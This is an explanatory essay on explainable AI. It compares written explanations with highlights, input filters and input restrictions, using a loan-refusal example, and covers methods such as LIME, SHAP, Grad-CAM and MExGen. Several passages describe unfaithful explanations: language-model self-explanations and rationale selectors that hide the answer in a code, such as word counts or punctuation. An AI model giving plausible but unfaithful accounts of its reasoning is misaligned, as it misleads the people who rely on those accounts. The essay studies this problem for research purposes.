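# Explaining AI decisions in words or by highlighting and filtering the input: which makes a system easier to understand and predict

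## Words and highlights as explanations

Explainable AI research tries to show people why an AI system produced the output it did. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn from examples how to turn inputs into outputs instead of following steps a programmer wrote. Such a model can sort X-rays, rank job applicants or answer questions in prose without producing a reason that a person could read. Researchers have tried to supply the reason in two broad ways. One is to explain the decision in ordinary sentences. The other is to work on the input, either by marking the parts that mattered most or by limiting what the model receives. Both are meant to help people understand a system and predict what it will do next, and it is not obvious which does this better.

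### One refusal, four explanations

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan of $15,000. Her form has thirty entries, including her income, existing debts, two late payments in the past year, four months in her current job, age and postcode. The bank's model calculates a score from the entries, and the bank refuses the loan because the score is below its cut-off.

The bank could send her a sentence: "We refused your application because your existing debts are high for your income." This is a verbal explanation, an account of a decision in ordinary sentences, whether written by a person or a machine. She can read it without any training, and it suggests that she pay off some debt and apply again. But she doesn't learn how low her debts would need to be, or whether the bank would have refused her anyway because of the late payments. She also can't tell whether the sentence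 came from a clerk, a template tied to the model's arithmetic, or a language model that has processed many refusal letters.

The bank could also return her own form with some of the entries shaded, darker for more influence on the score, with the debts darkest, then the late payments, then the four months in the job. Researchers call this display a highlight, or a saliency map when the input is an image. The shading is based on feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. It shows her several factors and a rough ranking, which a one-sentence letter would leave out, but not the reasoning that connects them. Four months in a job might count against her on its own or only in combination with the debts, and the shading would look the same in both cases. If the bank uses a single colour, she also cannot tell whether an entry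 hurt her or helped.

The bank might instead build its model in two stages. The first is a filter that picks five of the thirty entries, and the second computes the score from those five alone. If the bank shows her the five entries, and her age and postcode are not among them, she knows that the second stage received neither. Shading cannot assure her of this, because a pale entry may still have had some effect. But the first stage received the whole form, so her postcode may have influenced which five entries it picked. Nor does the filter show her how the second stage used those five.

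Finally, the bank might decide before training that its models will never receive an applicant's age or postcode. This rule is an input restriction. It applies to every applicant, and an auditor can check it without looking at her case. But it explains almost nothing about her refusal, because she learns only that the model did not use two entries, and nothing about the other twenty-eight. Even without her postcode, the model may get much of the same information from another entry, such as her employer's name.

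These methods are not quite comparable, because a filter or restriction is part of the system, while words and highlights only describe it. A written explanation or a highlighted form can therefore be wrong about the model, but a list of the entries that passed a filter is accurate as long as the engineers built the filter properly.

### Faithful, plausible and predictable

The bank needs explanations only because its model is opaque, meaning that a person cannot inspect it and follow how it gets from input to output. An opaque model is more commonly called a "black box". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, uses that term for models that give no access to their internal numbers or are too complex for people to follow. A short scorecard would not be opaque. If the bank took off ten points for each late payment and refused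 anyone below fifty, the applicant could work out the decision herself. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer models of that kind wherever they are feasible, but add that many modern models, including large language models, have no known version that people could read in this way.

An explanation of an opaque model can be convincing without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many researchers for conflating these two qualities and asked them to keep the terms separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

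Suppose the model rejected the loan application only because of the late payments, and the debts made no difference. The sentence about debts is then unfaithful but still plausible, because banks do refuse people over debt. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. If the model had learned from a quirk in its training data to mark down every application filed on a Sunday, a highlight on the filing date would be faithful, but most readers would take it for a display error.

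Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example, in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. The judge cannot detect the problem by reading closely, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. A survey on whether an explanation looks right can therefore measure only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation only approximates the computation behind it, so a user needs to know whether it is faithful enough for the model, the task and the case at hand.

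People can, however, test an explanation by what it enables them to do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they describe two tests for this. In forward simulation, a participant gets an input and predicts the output, such as whether the model will refuse another loan application. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input with its output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do with an altered version, called a counterfactual input. For the loan, that might be the same application with 5,000 dollars of debt paid off.

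Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs. A high score alone is weak evidence that an explanation helped, because people can guess many outputs from common sense and past cases. Simulatability gain isolates the explanation's effect by subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation from their accuracy with it. If a loan officer correctly predicts 62 of 100 decisions from past examples alone, and 70 after studying explanations of those examples, the gain is 8 percentage points.

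The loan officer, unlike the applicant, risks accepting a wrong recommendation from the model, because she has to make the final decision. Researchers call this over-reliance. Rong and colleagues use "overtrust" for a high rate of agreement with wrong decisions and "undertrust" for a low rate of agreement with correct ones. A good explanation would reduce both, but one that is merely plausible could easily increase overtrust, because the fluent sentence about debts reads just as well in the file of someone who would have repaid the loan.

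### Three meanings of "understandable"

There is no single test of whether sentences or highlights are easier to understand. Researchers may measure whether readers can predict what the system will do, whether they make better decisions with its help, or whether they say the explanation is clear. A form of explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

After a month of reading shaded forms, the loan officer may be able to predict nearly every refusal, including the mistaken ones, without knowing which ones are mistaken. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things the officer might know: the correct answer to the task (who will repay), the model's answer, and where the two differ. Which of these matters depends on the reader. On their account, a loan officer mainly needs the correct answer. A loan applicant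 may care more about what the model does, especially its errors, because she wants to know how to appeal.

Better decisions also don't show that anyone has understood the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would tend to accept the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, so they would perform better with the highlights than without, even though every highlight would misrepresent what had influenced the answer. Such a system might be enough for a bank that only wants fewer bad loans, but it wouldn't help an applicant who wanted to know what had counted against her.

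Reported clarity is the easiest of the three to collect. Researchers use a questionnaire to ask how far participants agree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Rong and colleagues call this subjective understanding, as opposed to the objective understanding tested by a prediction task, and warn that the two often differ. Ratings still have some value, since an explanation that people find unreadable is unlikely to help them. But a rating is evidence of how an explanation feels to read, and people can feel that they understand a system when they don't.

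### From printed rules to written reasons

In the early systems, there was little gap between a convincing explanation and a true one. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules taken from human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, its explanations grew out of a debugging command that printed the current rule in LISP, a programming language. The team then translated the rules into English and, in the two years after its first article appeared in 1973, added the commands WHY and HOW.

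*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a revised version of a 1977 paper, includes a sample session with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN lists what it has already established about the organism and then prints the rule that needs the answer. The rule is that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The doctor can then type HOW to ask where any of the listed facts came from. These sentences were translations of the rules the program was applying, so they could hardly be unfaithful to its reasoning. But MYCIN held no account of why a rule's conclusion followed from its premise, which made it poorly suited to teaching anyone who did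 not already know the medicine.

Neural networks ended that arrangement because they store what they learn as large arrays of numbers and have no written rules to translate. Several replacements date from around 2016. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a text filter on beer reviews. One component selects a few words, such as a phrase about the beer's ruby colour, and another predicts the reviewer's star rating from those words alone. LIME, a feature-attribution method that later user studies have often tested, appeared the same year.

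*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that identifies the species of a bird in a photograph and writes a sentence on why the label fits. The paper distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An "introspection" explanation reports how the model arrived at its label, for instance which of its internal filters responded strongly. A "justification" explanation points to visible evidence that is compatible with the label, such as the red eye of a western grebe. Hendricks and colleagues chose justification because it may be more useful to people who do not know how computer vision works. This made the sentences readable, but there is no guarantee that they reflect how the model arrived at its label.

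A large language model can explain its own answers, either after answering or in a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text it writes before the answer. These self-explanations are written in the same fluent prose whether or not they match what happened inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) cites preventing over-reliance on plausible but unfaithful explanations as a reason for testing self-explanations.

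### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Most papers that propose a method of explanation do not test it on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with people. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff did the study, gives the number as 126.

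The team worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications, for papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They then narrowed the search to papers that also mentioned some kind of human testing, which left 253. They checked these by hand, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 109 of the rest had not tested their explanations on people.

The 0.7% is better read as a lower limit than as an estimate, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. The published search pairs "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not with "study", so it could miss an abstract that contained only the phrase "user study". In response to doubts about their search, Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%.

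Other counts are higher. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 conference papers, one in five of which had evaluated a method with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11%. When they answered 25 of the same questions by hand, their answers matched the model's 88% of the time. A figure between about 10% and 20% is therefore more believable for the main conferences than 0.7%, but it still means that the great majority of methods have not been tested on people.

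Verbal explanations are especially likely to go untested, because prose seems not to need testing. Suh and colleagues found papers that treated a method as obviously explainable because its output was short or in natural language. Hosea Siu, one of the team, told the laboratory's news page that such qualities are "neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for explainability". The tests that researchers did run were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations consisted of questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

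## How highlights, filters and input restrictions work

To shade the loan applicant's form, the bank needs a number for each of the thirty entries. Many feature-attribution methods get these numbers by changing part of the input, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the same procedure works on a credit model, an image classifier or a chatbot. Filters and input restrictions don't need these extra runs, but the bank has to build them in before the model makes any decisions.

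### Changing the input and scoring the parts

Suppose the model estimates the applicant's risk of default at 0.80. An analyst replaces the applicant's debts with a typical customer's, and the risk falls to 0.55, so the debts score 0.25. The analyst then restores the debts and removes the late payments, which gives a risk of 0.62, so the late payments score 0.18. Changing only the length of employment to a typical value lowers the risk to 0.74, a score of 0.06. The analyst does the same for the other entries and shades each entry on the form according to its score.

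This method, called leave-one-out, needs only thirty-one runs of the model. It fails when entries are redundant. If either the debts or the late payments would be enough for a refusal, changing just one of them doesn't change the decision, so both score zero. More elaborate methods therefore change several entries at once.

The analyst also has to decide how to "remove" an entry, since the model might treat a blank income as an income of zero. In a text, the software can delete a word or replace it with a mask symbol, and in a photograph it can grey out a patch. Any of these methods can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and the scores depend partly on which one the analyst picks.

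### LIME: a simple copy of the model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Although a model may follow a very complicated rule across all possible inputs, a simple weighted sum can often approximate it for inputs very similar to the one being explained.

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It generates thousands of altered versions with random parts missing and runs the model on each. Then it looks for the weighted sum $g$ that best reproduces the model's outputs $f$, by minimising

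$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered version, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts are still present. $D$ measures how different $z$ is from $x$. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes errors count more when $z$ is close to $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly this effect falls off with distance. The user caps the number of parts that can have a nonzero weight, so that the result is short enough to read. Each part's weight is its score, which is positive if the part pushed towards the output and negative if it pushed against it.

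Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The highlights revealed this flaw in the data, which was not visible from the accuracy figure.

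Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", scoring each patch cannot explain the label, because no patch is responsible for it. And if the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will imitate it well, though the software can measure how poor the fit is and report this to the user.

The altered versions are also a random sample, so a second run may give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A bank could check this by running LIME several times on the same form and comparing the rankings.

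### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to score the parts of a model's input and called the result SHAP. Imagine giving the model the parts one at a time and noting how much the output changes when a particular part arrives. The change can depend on which parts are already there, so the method averages over every possible order:

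$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all parts, and $S$ is a group of parts that could arrive before part $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

Take a model that refuses a loan only if the applicant has both a missed payment and high debt. Write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and use an applicant with neither problem as the baseline. Then $v$ is 0 for no factors, 0 for the missed payment alone, 0 for the high debt alone, and 1 for both. Either nothing or the high debt can come before the missed payment, and each case covers half of the orders:

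$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same calculation gives 1/2 for the high debt. The two halves add up to 1, the whole difference between this applicant and the baseline. However, a bank that refused people for either factor alone would get the same two halves.

Other methods give different numbers for this rule. Leave-one-out gives each factor 1, because removing either one reverses the decision, so the scores add up to twice the output. If LIME fits its weighted sum to the four combinations, each factor gets between 1/2 and 1, depending on how fast the weight falls with distance. All of these scores are valid, because each method measures something slightly different about the same model.

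Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because they are the only scores of this additive type that satisfy three conditions. The scores and the baseline must add up to the model's output. An absent part must score zero. If the bank changes the model so that an entry contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other entries are, that entry's score must not fall.

That proof does not specify the baseline, which can greatly change the scores. SHAP usually compares the applicant with the average output for everyone in the data rather than with a spotless customer. Suppose 10% of the bank's applicants have a missed payment, 50% have high debt, and the two are unrelated. With nothing known about the applicant, the average output is 0.05. Adding only the missed payment raises it to 0.5, and adding only the high debt raises it to 0.1. The formula now gives the missed payment 0.675 and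 the debt 0.275. The missed payment scores higher because it is rarer, even though the rule and the applicant have not changed.

The software often fills in the "absent" parts with values from other people's records, as though the entries in a record were unrelated to each other. This can create impossible applicants, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the scores then depend partly on how the model handles them.

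The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Thirty entries have more than a billion possible combinations, so nobody computes the formula in full for an ordinary model of that size. Programs instead sample some of the orders or use a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee call Kernel SHAP. They showed that a regression like LIME's recovers the Shapley values if it weights the altered inputs in a particular way, giving the most weight to those with almost everything present or almost everything missing.

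### Maps from inside an image model

Anyone with access to a network's internal numbers can avoid most of these repeated runs by using gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients to produce saliency maps for convolutional networks, a type of image model built from layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a grid, $A^k$, that records where in the picture its pattern appears. Grad-CAM works out how strongly each grid in the last such layer affects the score $y^c$ for a label $c$, then adds the grids together in those proportions:

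$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the label. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat and the "dog" map the dog. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and the software stretches it over the photograph. It can therefore show that the cat's region mattered, but not whether the stripes or the ears did.

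Selvaraju and colleagues' Grad-CAM produces its map with one run forward through the network and part of one run back. It leaves the network unchanged, so the network's accuracy stays the same. An older method, CAM, required engineers to alter the network's final layers and retrain it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the altered network's first guess was wrong 33.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the original.

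### Highlights for generated text

All of these methods need the output to be a number. A credit model outputs one, but a language model that summarizes a news story outputs a paragraph, and there is no obvious way to subtract one paragraph from another. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a framework called MExGen, which removes part of the prompt, has the model write a new answer, and uses a function called a "scalarizer" to measure how similar the new answer is to the original. If the answer changes a lot, the removed part was important. In one example, MExGen traces the word "motorway" in a summary to "M54", the name of a road, in the article.

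If the model's owner discloses its word probabilities, the scalarizer can use those instead. It calculates how probable each word of the original answer is under the altered prompt, then averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some scalarizers that use only text led to highlights very similar to those from word probabilities. This is useful because companies often sell access only to a model's text.

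Length is a bigger problem here than it was for the loan form. By default, LIME makes thousands of altered inputs, and each requires a paid request to the model. MExGen starts with large units such as sentences and divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME also limits requests to a multiple of the number of units, for example ten per unit. At that rate, scoring every word of an article with 40 sentences and 800 words would take 8,000 requests, while scoring its sentences takes 400. If the user then splits the top three sentences into 60 words and leaves the other 37 whole, the second round has 97 units and takes 970 requests. The total is 1,370 requests, about a sixth of the number needed to score every word.

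Reducing the computation makes the scores somewhat less accurate. MExGen's reduced version of the Shapley calculation removes a sentence only together with its near neighbours. If the article states the same fact in its second and thirtieth sentences, removing either one leaves the other, and both may score close to zero, as the overlapping loan entries did under leave-one-out. A user who splits only the top-scoring sentences could then miss that fact. Even so, Monteiro Paes and colleagues report better results for MExGen than for the alternatives available to them in deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring parts and measure how much the answer changes.

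*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a different extension, which scores pairs of words instead of single words. In a fact-checking task, a name in the claim may matter only because the same name appears in the evidence. A score for the pair can show that link, which separate scores for each word cannot. But a text of 800 words has about 320,000 pairs, too many to shade on a page, so the software can display only a few.

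### Filters: select first, then predict

In the beer-review filter by Lei and colleagues, nobody marks the right words in advance. The selector, which picks the words, and the predictor, which receives them, train together. The training minimises the error in the predicted rating plus a penalty on the selection:

$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert.$$

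For each word, $z_t$ is 1 if the selector passes it on and 0 if not. The first term adds a penalty for every word passed on. The second adds a penalty for every switch between passing and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. In the beer experiments, Lei and colleagues made $\lambda_2$ twice as large as $\lambda_1$. A three-word phrase in mid-sentence then has a penalty of $7\lambda_1$, three for the words and four for the two switches. Three separate words involve six switches and have a penalty of $15\lambda_1$.

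The selected words were mostly on topic. To predict the rating for a beer's appearance, the system selected 14% of the text, and 96% of those words came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 80% for the feel of the beer in the mouth. In a second experiment, the system matched similar questions on a technical help forum. It scored 54.6 on a standard measure of search quality using about 12% of the words, compared with 53.0 using the full body of each question. Filtering did not lower the score, probably because the questions contained so much irrelevant detail. Using the titles alone gave a higher score of 60.0.

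Training the selector and predictor together is unreliable, however, because the selector has to learn by trial and error which words help the predictor. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) used a method called FRESH to avoid joint training. They first trained an ordinary classifier on the full text and used a feature-attribution method to score its words. An extractor kept the top-scoring words, or the continuous passage with the highest total, up to a fixed share of the text. They then trained a new classifier that received only these extracts. The scores only have to identify text that the new classifier can use. They don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because it doesn't make the final decisions.

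Jain and colleagues measured how much accuracy their filter lost on five tasks. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, for the best version of each method. The scores for both filters are slightly too high because the best versions were picked using the test results.

| Task | Average length in words | Share passed on | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
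| Sentiment of single sentences | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topic of news items | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Findings of medical trials | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Questions about a passage | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH does nearly as well as a model given the full text. That is a fair conclusion for film reviews, where the filter leaves more than 200 words, but not for single sentences, where it leaves three or four words and the score drops by nine points. It leaves only about six words of a news item, but a few words are often enough to identify a topic. How much a filter lowers the score therefore depends more on how much text remains and how much the task requires than on the percentage removed. The older method was also erratic. On single sentences, its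 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, while the best version of FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

A filter of this kind guarantees only that the predictor did not receive the rest of the text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily show why the extractor chose a passage or how the classifier used it. A passage also doesn't have to be specially chosen to support a decision. When they gave people a random continuous passage from each film review, 30% of its length, the readers identified the verdict correctly 84% of the time, compared with 92% for the best extracts from FRESH.

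### When the selection gives away the answer

The guarantee also has a loophole: the selector receives the full text, so it can signal the verdict through its choice of words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that passes the first word of a review if the verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor can then match the selector's verdict every time by counting the words. It still receives only the highlighted words, but a reader who sees "The film" highlighted doesn't learn why the review counted as negative.

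Many such codes are possible. The selector could pass the first word for one answer and the last word for the other, as in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), or a comma for one and a full stop for the other, as in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019). The training objective of Lei and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it rewards accurate predictions from short, unbroken selections, and a single comma is both short and unbroken.

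There is some evidence that real systems leak information this way. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to guess a system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews with two possible verdicts, where chance would give 50%, it correctly guessed 69% of the decisions made by Lei and colleagues' system and 54% of those made by FRESH. On news items with four topics, where chance would give 25%, it correctly guessed 41% and 35%, respectively.

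These results show that the pattern contains information about the decision, but not that the predictor used it, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. Some of that information could be present even if the selector only picks relevant words. If critics tend to put their complaints at the end of a review, such a selector will choose later words for negative reviews. FRESH's lower figure on film reviews makes sense because its extractor and final classifier are never trained together, so there is less opportunity for a shared code to develop.

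A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a favourable review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer was disappointed only that the film was so short. A selector that has learned to imitate human highlighting might produce a verdict based on the word "Iran" but highlight "disappointed" instead. The predictor, trained on such selections, reproduces the verdict. "Disappointed" then looks like a reason for the verdict, although it was determined by "Iran", which isn't highlighted.

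One remedy is to add a third model that tries to predict the answer from the words left out. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the selector's training penalises it whenever this third model does well, so it has to pass on the informative words and can't replace them with a code. For a review comparing a cloudy beer to swamp water, a version of the system without the third model selected "looks", "no" and "no", while the version with it selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". However, the third model can't show what the selector did with the words it chose, because it checks only that little of use remains in the others.

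Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the prediction before selecting the words. The predictor decides from the full text, a selector then picks out words as evidence for that decision, and a final check confirms that these words alone lead to the same result. This preserves the original model's accuracy, and the selector cannot influence the decision. However, because the predictor has received the full text, the method no longer guarantees that the decision depends only on the selected words, which made filters attractive, and is close to a highlight with a built-in test.

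A cruder solution for the bank is to have the selector pass the same five entries for every applicant. A selector that picks different entries for different applicants can encode an answer in its choice, and fixing the entries removes that choice. The filter then becomes an input restriction.

### Limits fixed in advance

The simplest restriction is to leave a variable out, as the bank did with age and postcode. Lenders sometimes do this because the law forbids them to use the variable. A model trained without postcodes will make more use of other entries that carry similar information, so blanking the postcode in a finished model shows only how much that model relied on it. The bank can measure how much the remaining entries reveal by training a second model to guess an applicant's postcode from them. If the guesses are much better than chance, the credit model still has access to information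 about postcode.

The accuracy lost by leaving out a variable is the difference in accuracy between a model trained with it and one trained without it. If there is no difference, the variable may have been irrelevant, or other variables may have fully substituted for it, so that excluding it changed very little.

A small scoring model limits both the number of inputs and the arithmetic. Suppose the bank starts every applicant at 80 points. It takes off 10 for each late payment, 20 if debts exceed 40% of income and 15 for less than a year in the current job, and refuses anyone below 50. The woman has two late payments and has been in her job for four months, so if her debts exceed 40% of her income, she scores 25. She can work out that paying off her debts would raise her score only to 45, which is still too low. Waiting until she has been in the job for a year as well would raise it to 60,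 and she would pass. She couldn't calculate this from a highlight, because it leaves out both the points and the cut-off.

A model that uses only simple arithmetic can still be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user could follow a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of significant inputs, even if every weight were shown. In the beer experiments, Lei and colleagues compared their network with a linear model based on single words and pairs of words. The linear model had 2.5 million parameters, so it was no easier to read, and it was less accurate, with a squared error of 0.0154 against 0.0087 for a neural network trained on the same data. A scorecard is understandable because it is short, and whether a short one is accurate enough depends on the task. Five well-chosen entries may be nearly enough for credit decisions, but no one could write a useful scorecard based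 on the pixels of an X-ray.

Information-bottleneck training limits the amount of information that reaches the deciding stage, whatever form it takes. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the part or summary of it that gets through, the training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \beta\, I(X;Z),$$

where $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $X$ on average. Engineers set the price $\beta$. At a price of zero everything can pass, and as the price rises the model has to drop whatever contributes least to its accuracy. In many versions $Z$ is a list of numbers that means nothing to a person, so the limit is real but explains nothing.

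Engineers can also apply the idea to a text filter by setting a normal rate at which words pass and charging for departures from it. If the rate is $r$ and the selector passes a word with probability $p$, the charge in bits is

$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

With a rate of 20%, a word that passes at random one time in five adds nothing to the penalty, because its passing reveals nothing about the text. A word that is certain to pass adds 2.3 bits, and one that is certain to be dropped adds 0.3, so choosing exactly 20 words from a review of 100 adds about 72 bits. The penalty encourages the selector to be definite only about words that improve the prediction. It does not close the loophole in filters, because the answer to a yes-or-no question takes up at most one bit, and a code for it would fit easily within 72 bits.

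### What remains practical for large language models

For someone who can only send prompts to a large language model and read its replies, methods that change the prompt are the main option. Full Shapley values are impractical to compute, and LIME with its usual settings needs many queries, but MExGen was designed for this situation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran it on a model with 20 billion parameters through such an interface. More recently, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used it to score both sentences and individual words for three open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. These models have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the passages were short.

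Requests to larger systems are slower and more expensive, particularly if the model writes a long chain of thought before each answer, because it has to write a new one for every altered prompt. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so two replies to the same prompt can differ. Some of the change that MExGen measures will then be noise unless the user repeats each request or turns the randomness off.

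Gradient methods need far fewer runs, but they require the model's internal numbers, which companies with closed models do not release. They can still be used on open models, and Sun cites work from 2023 to 2026 that adapts the main families of highlight methods to models that write long answers one piece at a time.

The FRESH experiments used BERT and its relatives, language models far smaller than today's, and trained a classifier specially for the extracts. A developer can get a similar effect with a large model by sending it only selected passages from a document. The guarantee is weaker than it was for the beer reviews, because the model may have learned the contents of a well-known document in training and can still draw on passages it wasn't sent.

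Input restrictions have the same problem. A bank can delete postcodes from every prompt, but it can't remove what a general-purpose model has already learned about neighbourhoods, employers and surnames. It also can't replace the model with a scorecard for tasks that involve open-ended text. But it can limit the model to reading documents and filling in a few entries, such as the number of late payments, and use a scorecard to make the decision. An employee can then compare each entry with the document it came from, and the applicant can check the scorecard's arithmetic.

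## How verbal explanations are produced

The shading on the loan applicant's form comes from a calculation on the model, but a sentence about her debts can come from several kinds of sources, each of which allows different errors.

### Learning from explanations that people wrote

A model can learn to explain its decisions by training on explanations written by people. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected such explanations for the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They started from about 570,000 sentence pairs that were already labeled and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to explain the labels.

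Each worker received a pair of sentences with its correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. For the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," the explanation was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Some workers just filled in a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]." These explanations made up 11% of the total, and Camburu and colleagues replaced them. They estimated that about 10% of the final explanations were still wrong or incomplete, and 20% for pairs in which the first sentence implied the second. A later system, *NILE* (2020), discarded further training examples in which the explanation contained one of the two sentences in full.

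Camburu and colleagues then trained a network with one part that chose the label and another that wrote the explanation. Both parts used the same internal summary of the two sentences, and the writing part also received the chosen label. The network chose the correct label 83.96% of the time, about as often as a version that wrote no explanations (84.01%). It labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only 35% of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

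Even a correct explanation may not describe how the network chose its label. The workers explained why a label was right, and the network was trained to write what they would have written. Training never compared the explanation with what had determined the label. This matters because the data contains shortcuts. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" are common in contradictions, and a model that receives only the second sentence can get 67% of the labels right. The labelling part could rely on "sleeping" while the writing part produces a sensible comparison of the two scenes.

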